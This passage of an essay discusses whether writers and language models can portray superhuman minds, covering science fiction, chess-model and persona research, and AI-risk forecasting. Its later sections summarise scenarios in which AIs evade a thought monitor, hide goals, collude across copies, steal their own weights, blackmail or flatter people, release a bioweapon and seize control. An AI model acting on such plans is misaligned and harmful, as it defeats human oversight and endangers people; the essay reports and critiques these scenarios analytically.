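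His approach has a great advantage over Lem's because readers can be fond of a Mind. Golem has no character beyond the one it adopts, so readers find it hard to worry about what will happen to it.

### The lesson in *The Black Cloud*

The astronomer Fred Hoyle also let his superhuman mind talk, and then had it try to teach. In *The Black Cloud* (1957), a huge cloud of gas settles around the Sun. Scientists discover that it is intelligent and teach it English by radio. When they play it Beethoven's "Hammerklavier" Sonata, it asks to hear the first part again, thirty per cent faster. Beethoven's metronome marking for that movement is faster than most pianists dare to play it. Hoyle therefore needed only one fact about the score, which readers can check, to give the Cloud better musical judgement than its hosts.

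Before the Cloud leaves the solar system, it agrees to pass on what it knows. Two scientists try in turn to take in the lesson, and both die, so Hoyle never has to write the lesson itself. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says the men die because their minds are too rigidly programmed to cope with the new data, and compares them with the people in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) who use an alien race's machinery for raising intelligence.

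Bright flashing lights can give some people seizures without teaching them anything, so the deaths don't prove that the lesson was wise. The explanation, that old habits of thought killed the scientists, is more convincing because it fits something readers know. A person who has driven on the left for thirty years may make mistakes on the right that a beginner wouldn't. If the explanation is correct, somebody who knew less than the scientists would have been safer. In his preface, Hoyle called the novel a frolic, though he added that very little in it could not conceivably happen.

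### Why don't the aliens in *Blindsight* need a voice?

In Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), not understanding is part of the narrator's job. Siri Keeton reports to Earth on the work of specialists whose minds are too advanced for ordinary people to follow. Surgeons removed half his brain when he was a child, and he has learned to read people from their gestures, voices and choice of words. He can tell what conclusion an expert has reached without understanding the reasoning. Stapledon's journalist, by contrast, missed most of what John was thinking because he was only a family friend.

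Siri's crew meet an enormous alien object that calls itself Rorschach and speaks fluent English, learned from human transmissions. The ship's linguist grows suspicious of its answers and concludes that it is combining words by their patterns without understanding them. She insults it to make her point to her horrified shipmates. Watts could write Rorschach's dialogue in ordinary English because the dialogue doesn't have to show its intelligence.

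The creatures inside Rorschach show their intelligence by what they do. One of them escapes notice by moving only when the observer's eyes are jumping from one point to another. People see almost nothing during these jumps. If you look from one of your eyes to the other in a mirror, you won't see them move, although somebody standing beside you will. To exploit this, the creature has to work out the timing of a nervous system it has only just encountered and match its movements to it. Any reader can understand this feat, even though no human could perform it. Watts based many of the book's ideas on published research, which he lists in his notes at the end.

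The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that these aliens far outperform people because they don't waste effort on being conscious. Bruce Sterling used a similar idea earlier in "Swarm" (1982), in which a hive without consciousness can produce a superintelligence when it needs one and dispose of it afterwards.

If an alien has no experiences, an author can't get them wrong, so Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat doesn't arise. But the author still has to think of something intelligent for the alien to do, and Watts took his idea from research on human eyesight.

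### Alien or merely obscure?

A. E. van Vogt's heroes also reach conclusions that readers couldn't have reached, but these often seem silly, as *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* complained. Gilbert Gosseyn, the hero of *The World of Null-A* (1945), has an extra brain and training in "non-Aristotelian" logic.

Van Vogt's method may be partly to blame. In his essay "Complication in the Science Fiction Story" (1947), he recommended writing in scenes of about 800 words, and he liked to keep adding complications. At one per scene, an 80,000-word novel would need a hundred. Some of Gosseyn's brilliant leaps may mark the places where van Vogt had a new idea for the plot. Many readers enjoyed the speed and strangeness. Van Vogt revised the book twice, in 1948 and 1970.

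One way to tell alien thinking from obscurity is to change a detail and see whether it makes a difference. If Hoyle's Cloud had asked for Beethoven to be played thirty per cent slower, it would have moved away from the composer's own marking. If Watts's creature had moved while the observer's eyes were still, the observer would have seen it. But nobody would have noticed if Lem had written "n-dagfunk" instead of "n-dighunk", or if a conclusion that Gosseyn reaches for no visible reason had been a different one.

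It also helps if the author explains why we can't follow. Golem's sentences would take too long to translate, and the Cloud's pupils knew too much that was wrong. "Non-Aristotelian" is only a label unless the author says which ordinary rule the hero has given up, as van Vogt could have done. In some real systems of logic, a statement can be neither true nor false, so proving that it isn't true doesn't prove it false. A detective who reasoned like this might refuse to conclude that a suspect was guilty after his alibi collapsed, and readers could see why, even if they would have convicted him.

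Both tests favour thinking that readers can at least partly understand. If there are thoughts that no human could grasp, a perfect transcript of one would fail both tests, because readers couldn't tell which changes mattered. The Encyclopedia praises the evolved minds in Damien Broderick's *The Judas Mandala* (1982) for elaborate ideas that hover "just this side of comprehensibility". If Broderick had gone any further, his readers could not have known whether he had succeeded.

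## Does the limit hold when the author is a language model?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also write stories. It learns mainly by predicting the next word in texts that people wrote. This suggests two limits: the model might never become cleverer than the people it learned from, and its characters might never be cleverer than the model. Models have already passed the first limit, but the second has held up much better.

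### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argued against the first limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

The person who wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them, as the novelist did for the number on the blackboard, but anyone predicting the list has to find the primes from the product. To do this reliably, a model would need the heroine's ability, even if the person who wrote the list didn't have it.

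Writers have other advantages over anyone trying to predict them. A scientist writing up an experiment has already seen the results. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in about 200 steps of calculation, by Yudkowsky's estimate. Even mistakes take skill to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you well enough to guess your errors and make them when she plays you, although she is less error-prone than you are.

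According to the argument about Deep Blue, predicting a player's every move takes at least that player's skill. Yudkowsky adds that predicting a writer can take much more ability than the writer has. A model that learns from human text can therefore keep improving its predictions after it reaches human-level ability.

This doesn't show that any model will get that far. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers, and a model that fails to factor them loses little of its score. Some readers accepted his conclusion but disputed his claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. The difficulty of a task doesn't tell you how well a particular system will do it, and people also have goals they never fully achieve. One reader who defended Yudkowsky granted that practically any task, including chess, leaves room to surpass human ability.

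Another commenter wrote in 2024 that the question had become academic, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. They also reward models for correct answers, whether or not a person could have written them. AlphaZero's chess and OpenAI's 2026 mathematics both went beyond what people had managed. How far imitation alone can go is still worth knowing, and researchers have tested this with chess.

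### The chess model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from Lichess. The models learned only from lines of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without seeing a board or being told the rules. One model learned from players rated 1000 or lower, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500, the rating Lichess gives newcomers. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings so that the researchers could work out the model's rating.

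The first two models reached ratings of about 1500, which put the first some 500 points above the best players it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead can expect to score about 95 per cent.

They managed this only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. A chess model gives every possible move a probability. At temperature 1, it picks a move at random according to those probabilities, as RandomBlue did with your forecasts of Deep Blue. Close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

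Suppose that 40 per cent of weak players find the only good move in a position, and 10 per cent choose each of six blunders. A perfect imitator of these players gives the moves those probabilities.

- At temperature 1, it plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, just as the players do.
- At temperature 0.5, the usual method squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The good move's share becomes 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent.
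- Close to zero, it plays the good move almost every time.

In effect, the players vote, and the good move gets the most votes because the players who missed it made different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a model sampling at temperature 1 can't outperform the best of the people it imitates, because its results are the average of theirs.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Gains of that size can decide a game, since a weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose to a single blunder.

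The third model didn't rise above 1500. Voting can fail if all the players who miss the good move choose the same bad capture. That capture then gets 60 per cent of the votes, so at a low temperature the model blunders every time and plays this position worse than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They did find less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, but that could also mean that better players agree more often on good moves.

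The researchers cautioned that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't. It also didn't make their models strong. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model, also trained only by prediction but without the low rating cap. This model beat the third *Transcendence* model in 163 of 200 games, drew 30 and lost 7. Its developers had expected a large gap because of the cap. The models differ in other ways too, but learning from stronger players probably accounts for much of the result.

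### What can a model learn from many people?

Voting is only one way for an imitator to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a made-up world so that their models couldn't already know the answers. They created simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true and false things about this world, had them write about it, and trained language models on the writing.

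The first experiment tested voting. Each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

If many people share the same misconception, voting won't remove it. The model can still do well if people mostly write about subjects they understand, as when lawyers write more about law than other people do. In this second test, each expert knew as little as one per cent of the facts, but with enough experts the model's answers were almost all correct.

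The third test required models to combine facts that no single expert knew. Suppose one expert knows who the mayor of a town is and another knows where that person was born, but neither alone can say where the mayor was born. A model that had to answer such questions directly got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guess based on which names often appear together. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the mayor's name, it got more than 60 per cent right.

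This last test comes closest to requiring a thought that nobody in the training data had, and it was the hardest for the models, but the data already contained every fact needed for the answer. Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Imitation alone can thus give a model much the same advantages that a novelist gets from consulting a hundred specialists.

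### Does telling a model to be an expert make it one?

People often begin a request with something like "You are a world-class physicist". If a model could play a character smarter than itself, the physicist should correctly answer questions that the model otherwise gets wrong.

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Savir Basil, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant subject made no significant difference to its score, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to be a layperson or a child usually lowered its score.

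Other researchers have found small effects in both directions. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine openly available models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37 per cent of the tasks when it played a fairly specialised expert. But when Gemma-2-27B played a very specialised expert, it got worse on 22 per cent of the tasks and improved on half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage points. A gain of a few points from the word "expert" may therefore have little to do with expertise.

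*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that telling a model to act as an expert reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent. Longer descriptions of the expert reduced it further, to 66.3 per cent. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a mathematician. The paper also found that expert roles improved some writing and made answers better organised.

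The best evidence for expert roles comes from tasks without a single right answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and gave them to eight models with and without the role. Another model judged whether the answers showed an expert's depth, and a program checked whether they followed simple instructions, such as a word limit. The table gives the changes in percentage points for five of the models.

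| Model | Expert depth | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Most models gave deeper answers in the expert role, and not just because the answers were longer. But all eight followed instructions less reliably. In the researchers' example, a model with no role gives generic advice when asked for a short guide to treating heart failure. When told to answer as a cardiologist, it goes into more detail but also makes up a reference.

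### Drawing out ability and adding it

A model doesn't always do its best by default. Suppose it solves a problem three times in ten when you just ask, and six times in ten when you tell it to be a famous mathematician. The role has drawn out an ability the model already had. If the model had failed a thousand times without the role and then began to succeed with it, the role would seem to have added an ability. The experiments on roles mostly report average scores, so they can't rule out that roles add abilities, but their results can be explained without assuming so. Hu and colleagues concluded that a role can only amplify what a model has kept from its training.

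Chess shows the difference more clearly. The model Maia-2 predicts how people of a given rating will move, including their mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move at a high one, to find out whether the low setting made the model lose track of what was happening on the board.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple programs to read Maia-2's internal activity and detect 172 features of a chess position, such as a threat to a particular piece. These programs were correct about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between ratings. At the novice setting, the activity still contained information about the threat, but the model's move didn't address it. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns that activity into a move. At the lowest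 ratings, this increased how often the model found the best move from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

This is a large improvement, but the researchers recovered an ability Maia-2 already had, since they had trained the last layer to choose moves that the model found at its highest setting. That setting covers everyone rated 2000 or above, so nobody can set Maia-2 to play like a program rated 3500. To add that ability, its developers would have to train it on much stronger games or reward it for winning.

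### Models are also bad at playing people who know less

Language models often have difficulty portraying characters less capable than themselves, even though Vinge's Law limits only characters who are smarter than their author. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 got 99.0 per cent of its mathematics problems right when told to play a weak student, although most other models did noticeably worse in that role. In the same tests, playing a strong student usually changed a model's accuracy by less than six percentage points.

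Newer models still have this problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that when two Gemini models were told to act like ten-year-olds taking a reading test, nearly all their simulated pupils got almost perfect marks. The more capable model was even less realistic. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) found that giving models a character with little ability did not by itself stop them from using their own abilities. Extra instructions made some models hold back, but one of these, Gemma, then sounded less like its character.

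A novelist writing a child character has a similar problem, because it is hard to ignore what you know. But if the child uses calculus, the novelist can notice and cut the line.

### Geniuses in stories written by models

A language model has a further difficulty in writing about a superintelligence, because it learned from stories written by people. If it predicts well, it will write what a novelist would make the superintelligence say. The result may be a good imitation of Lem or Chiang, but it will also leave out the reasoning where they did. The model can do better if it works on the character's problem before writing the scene, as human authors do. It could then give a fictional mathematician a proof that no novelist could have found, but the model would still have to find the proof itself.

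Nobody appears to have published a study of whether readers find the geniuses in models' stories convincing. The closest evidence concerns villains. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 played the manipulative, deceitful Maeve and the suspicious, strategic Erawan, and made both act on impulse instead of scheming. The researchers think this is probably because safety training discourages deceptive language more than open aggression. GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, ranked only tenth for general ability. A model intelligent enough to write a clever schemer may therefore still write a stupid one.

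Detective stories would be a natural place to look for clever characters. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) sets out a way to compare models' mysteries with those of Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie. It measures whether the clues let a reader predict the solution, since readers who already know the ending may wrongly feel they could have guessed it. This could identify stories in which the detective is right but the clues don't support the solution. It wouldn't show that the detective is clever, because a mystery can give readers every clue they need and still have a foolish detective.

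## What does this imply for scenarios about superintelligence?

A novelist can avoid depicting a superhuman mind, but someone forecasting the future of AI may have to say what one would do. Vinge thought the forecaster would be no better at this than the novelist. He argued this in "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the online copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and says he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

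### The opaque wall

Vinge suspected that science fiction writers had felt the effects first. Those who tried to work out what technology would do for us increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to belong to superhuman beings. He expected other creative people to have the same trouble. Comic book writers had told him they worried about how to show anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce everything a reader might see.

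His inference from fiction to forecasting goes roughly like this:

1. Writers can't portray minds far more intelligent than their own.
2. Once such minds exist, they will drive events.
3. So nobody can forecast events after that point.

A limit on novelists doesn't imply the same limit on forecasters, because the two need different things. A novelist has to describe the specific things a superhuman mind does. A forecaster can leave those details out, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. But the insurer relies on records of past fires, and there are no comparable records for superintelligence. If forecasters do face a similar limit, the lack of records is a better explanation for it than the difficulty of writing dialogue.

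The wall can't be completely opaque either, because Vinge describes what is behind it. He expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thinks humanity might die out. He also imagines minds of about human ability surviving as components of greater ones, some of them only processing signals.

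He bases all this on what computers can do. Computers can already copy programs, and networks already carry more than speech, so he asks what would happen if a mind had the same advantages. His forecasts describe abilities, as one might describe a dog's sense of smell, and none of them includes a superhuman thought.

### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen separated the essay's assumptions in a blog post written shortly before his 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery* came out. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, sets out three events:

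- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes "utterly unrecognizable".

Since C needs B and B needs A, the probability of C is p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B). Nielsen asks what range of values a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understands about brains or intelligence, but doesn't argue for particular ones. To justify giving human-level AI a 1 per cent chance, somebody would need a deep insight into how thought works, and he doubts anybody has one. He also cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

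| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

A commenter pointed out that the answer depends on how many steps you count. If you split the last step in two and allow each half 0.2 to 0.9, its range widens to between 0.04 and 0.81. Nielsen replied, correctly, that splitting a step can't change its probability, but the commenter's complaint was about the ranges. If you give every step a similar range, you can make the lower limit as small as you like by naming more steps.

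None of the three steps amounts to Vinge's wall. A reader objected to "utterly unrecognizable" because the continents would still be there, and Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague. Even an enormous change can be easy to foresee. If engineers are about to flood a valley for a reservoir, the villagers know that their whole village will disappear and that the church will be under water.

Another commenter noted that the transformation might not need minds beyond the human range. If you could copy a good engineer like a file and run her faster, a million copies would transform the economy, but other engineers could still follow their thoughts. The future would be opaque only if a fourth claim were also true, that nobody can say anything useful beforehand about what the new minds will bring about.

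### What does a forecaster need to know?

Yudkowsky rejects this fourth claim because Vingean uncertainty applies much more to a smarter agent's moves than to the outcome. For cases where nobody knows the agent's goal, he relies in a LessWrong entry on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same things are useful for many different goals. A mind that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to build cathedrals can both use energy, computers and freedom from interference, so a forecaster might expect either to acquire them. The argument is weaker for modest goals, since a mind that only wants to finish a crossword has little use for large amounts of energy.

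Predicting the outcome takes more than knowing that the agent is clever:

- The forecaster has to know the agent's goal, or at least its limits. A grandmaster playing her five-year-old niece may be trying to lose, and she can do that as skilfully as she wins.
- The agent has to be better than its opponents at the task in question. Being superb at chess doesn't make anybody good at poker.
- The task has to leave room for better strategies. A chess player with only a king left can't win, however brilliant she is, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

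Noughts and crosses leaves almost no room for greater intelligence to help. Suppose a superintelligence plays crosses and takes the centre. You take the top left corner and it takes the bottom right. You take the top right, which threatens to complete the top row, so it has to take the top middle. That threatens the middle column, so you take the bottom middle. It takes the middle left, you block at the middle right, and it fills the last square for a draw.

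The machine's intelligence made no difference in noughts and crosses. When you threatened the top row, you knew exactly where it would play, and anyone who expected the smarter player to win was wrong. According to LessWrong, this happens when a domain is very simple and "sufficiently closed", which here means that nothing outside the grid matters. If the machine can talk, it might offer you a thousand pounds to leave a row unblocked, and the game would no longer be simple.

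Vinge made a prediction of this kind in his own essay. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of your own time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He doesn't say what the advice would be, and he doesn't need to, because the prisoner wants to get out, has a million times as long to think, and deals with masters who act on the advice. The prisoner would have much less opportunity to escape if the masters only asked for the factors of large numbers and checked every answer by multiplying.

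Physics also limits what any mind can do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess programs to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". In discussing power lines and wireless power, the essay suggests that a superintelligence would use something humans had at least considered. If so, forecasters can narrow down what a superintelligence could achieve even when they can't design its machines.

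### How much room is there in politics?

People who accept all this can still disagree about whether a superintelligence could take over the world. In a debate among Astral Codex Ten commenters, one sceptic doubted that an IQ of 300 would be more useful in politics than an IQ of 200, since officials could refuse to believe the machine. Another asked how clever you would have to be to throw a pebble so that the avalanche flowed up the mountain.

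Others replied that persuasion is itself a kind of intelligence, and that a machine could compose a separate argument for each of eight billion people. One pointed to Hernán Cortés, who fought the Aztecs mostly with swords and spears and relied heavily on tactics and diplomacy. A reader objected that this may be survivorship bias, because thousands of equally able adventurers may have had worse luck. There was also disagreement about whether copies of an AI would work together, given that two copies of Stockfish play to beat each other.

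Politics is neither small nor closed, so it must leave some room for better strategies. Nobody has measured how much room there is, or how far determined opponents could reduce it.

This uncertainty shows in estimates of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yampolskiy can consistently believe that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions and be almost sure of the result. He and LeCun presumably disagree about what goals AIs will have and whether people can control them. Some people also use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

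Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) estimates with the work of John Graunt, who studied London's parish death records in 1662. He found that about 36 in every 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records, which isn't possible for p(doom).

### How Sable wins

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle third is a story about an AI called Sable. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the plot in his review at Astral Codex Ten.

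A company called Galvanic builds Sable and sets it to work on hard mathematics problems, using all its processors at once. Galvanic has told Sable not to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. Sable gradually develops a different way of thinking that lets it plan to improve itself and escape. It arranges for these intentions to survive in the weaker version that Galvanic releases to the public.

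Some of the released copies contact each other. They steal Sable's own program and use stolen cryptocurrency to rent computers. They recruit people, including some who believe Sable is their boyfriend, and sabotage rival companies. Then Sable releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but a month later gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the virus targets AI researchers first. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. It may kill people deliberately, or its factories may produce so much waste heat that the oceans boil.

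Readers can follow much of Sable's strategy. It leaves people alive at first because it needs them to maintain the data centres. It makes people sick because frightened people will hand over computers they would otherwise guard. Yudkowsky and Soares thought of this, and a good thriller writer could have too.

Yudkowsky and Soares can't show the technical work in the same way. They say that the virus causes cancer a month later, but they don't design the virus, and publishing a real design would be dangerous. Sable also puts off becoming fully superintelligent until it can solve its own alignment problem, which is making sure its improved self will keep its current goals. It later solves the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent much of their careers on alignment, and they argue in the same book that nobody knows how to do it, so they couldn't have written out Sable's solution.

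Sable's private thoughts are also hard to portray. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a 40-minute video of the story, explains that Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, so readers only see its reasoning in translation. Yudkowsky and Soares explain Sable's new way of thinking with a good comparison, the difference between talking about gods throwing lightning and talking about electrical discharges in a storm, but both are human ways of thinking.

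### Why tell it that way?

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may seem plausible, but the chance of that exact sequence becomes very small after only a few. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the route to it.

They chose this route partly because it was easy to write, as they admit in *Why did you pick this setup?*. A story set further in the future would have needed more invented technology. They also expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers wouldn't believe. To explain social media or obesity to somebody in 1925, you would first have to explain a series of inventions and then change their picture of the world. So they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

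They also slowed it down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9, where Sable is already superintelligent. That jump would have removed most of the scheming that human authors can write.

Chapter 9 relies on knowledge of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they couldn't know which technologies a superintelligence would invent, so they asked what physics allows. For example, a star contains a great deal of hydrogen and wastes much of its energy, so a superintelligence might pull the hydrogen out and fuse it in a reactor. Other people had already proposed most of these ideas, and Yudkowsky and Soares give references for them. As the minds in the book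 become more capable, the description shifts from their decisions toward their machines.

Alexander thinks the story is unnecessarily dramatic, and he objects most to the new technique that makes Sable suddenly more intelligent when it runs on many processors. He doesn't think anything like it exists, and it happens to produce exactly the future that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, in which one AI becomes dangerous before anyone notices. People who expect many competing AIs to improve over several years would not accept that starting point.

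### What does *AI 2027* do differently?

Alexander had published a rival scenario, *AI 2027*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others in April 2025. They presented it as their best guess about how events might go, but admitted that the task was impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. They also said that their account was less reliable after 2026, because AIs would then be speeding up AI research.

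In AI 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain builds a series of models from Agent-1 to Agent-5. The early part of the scenario follows trends in computing power and software. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person, so each copy does about a year's work in a week. These figures give readers an idea of how much thinking the copies do, but the scenario can't reproduce a week of it.

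Agent-4's plan is simple. It does useful work, hides its goals, and tries to design a successor that will be loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. An ambitious person could have thought of this. The scenario then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going despite the warning signs, and people give the AIs more and more control until the AIs kill them with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds models whose reasoning people can monitor.

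Alexander calls *AI 2027* "a boring story" and means it as praise. People give the AI power because they find it profitable, so it doesn't need to commit a series of daring crimes. This makes the scenario easier to believe and leaves its authors with fewer clever schemes to invent. Alexander helped write it, so he is not a neutral judge.

A contributor to Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted* complains about a forecast told as a neat narrative, in which the exponential curves are smooth and everything fits together. So many narrative details make it hard to tell which claims the forecasters stand behind. *AI 2027* is open to this complaint. If OpenBrain's third model arrived eight months late, it would be unclear whether the forecast had been wrong or had been right about everything important. Sable's creators avoid this problem by disowning the details of their story, but then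 readers can't use those details to check their claims.

### Can anyone assess a threat without a plan?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is too vague to assess, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies instead of a theory that data could refute. Their objection could still be right even though they have an interest in the answer. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, and they open by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world.

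They aim it mainly at the book's claims about AIs' motives. Since no superintelligence exists to provide evidence, they ask what the theory predicts about systems that people can already test. If an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that training has taught it to seem friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. The book's website offers some evidence, including an AI that blackmailed people in a test and another that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are human behaviour, so they hardly show that AIs have alien drives. People also lie, steal and sabotage their rivals, as Sable does.

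It would be unfair to demand the AI's exact plan. A club player can't say how he will lose to Magnus Carlsen, but that is no reason to bet on himself. He does, however, have good evidence that Carlsen wants to win and that chess rewards skill, and a forecaster of doom needs similar evidence about an AI's goals and abilities. A reviewer for Lawfare finds this evidence missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's book and lists three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

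Barnett and colleagues also doubt that AI superiority will arrive all at once. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend some time in a similar position, which would give people a chance to notice and correct problems.

Defenders of such scenarios can reply that a plan written by humans is only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If two authors can think of a way to overthrow humanity, a superintelligence could at least use their plan, and it would probably find a better one. This reasoning is sound, because having more options can't make the best option worse. But a plan sets a useful lower bound only if it has a reasonable chance of working in reality, and its success in a novel doesn't show that it does, because the novelist decides what happens.

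Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Sable has many options, which can greatly improve its chances. A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of success, will work about once in a thousand attempts. If Sable can try three independent ways of carrying out each step, it has a 26 per cent chance of getting through all ten. The ending of a story can therefore be much more likely than the particular sequence of events that the story describes.

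Having three targets won't help Sable much unless its attempts to persuade them are independent. If officials don't trust machines, Sable may fail with the president, the generals and the newspapers for the same reason. The lower bound also depends on steps that nobody has worked out, because writing "Sable solves alignment" doesn't provide a method for solving it. And a successful plan shows only what an AI could do if it wanted to, so it isn't evidence about the AI's motives.

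The reviewer in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* is impatient with people who disagree with much of the book but recommend it anyway because they think anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good. "Details matter," the reviewer writes, though some details of a scenario matter much more than others. A great deal depends on whether one AI can improve as suddenly as Sable does, and little on whether Sable steals cryptocurrency or borrows money.

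### Should a story change your mind?

Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence long before he wrote Sable's story. He named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence*, and developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to explain advanced AI, people kept asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They used the films as if they were historical cases, even though they didn't believe the films were true.

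He points out that a novelist can't write "I don't know", and illustrates why with a story that includes its author's uncertainty. Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft with the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters. The weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar, and a 45 per cent chance of being a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge. There is also a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer went instead of Bob. Nobody would read a whole novel written this way, but forecasters should think like this.

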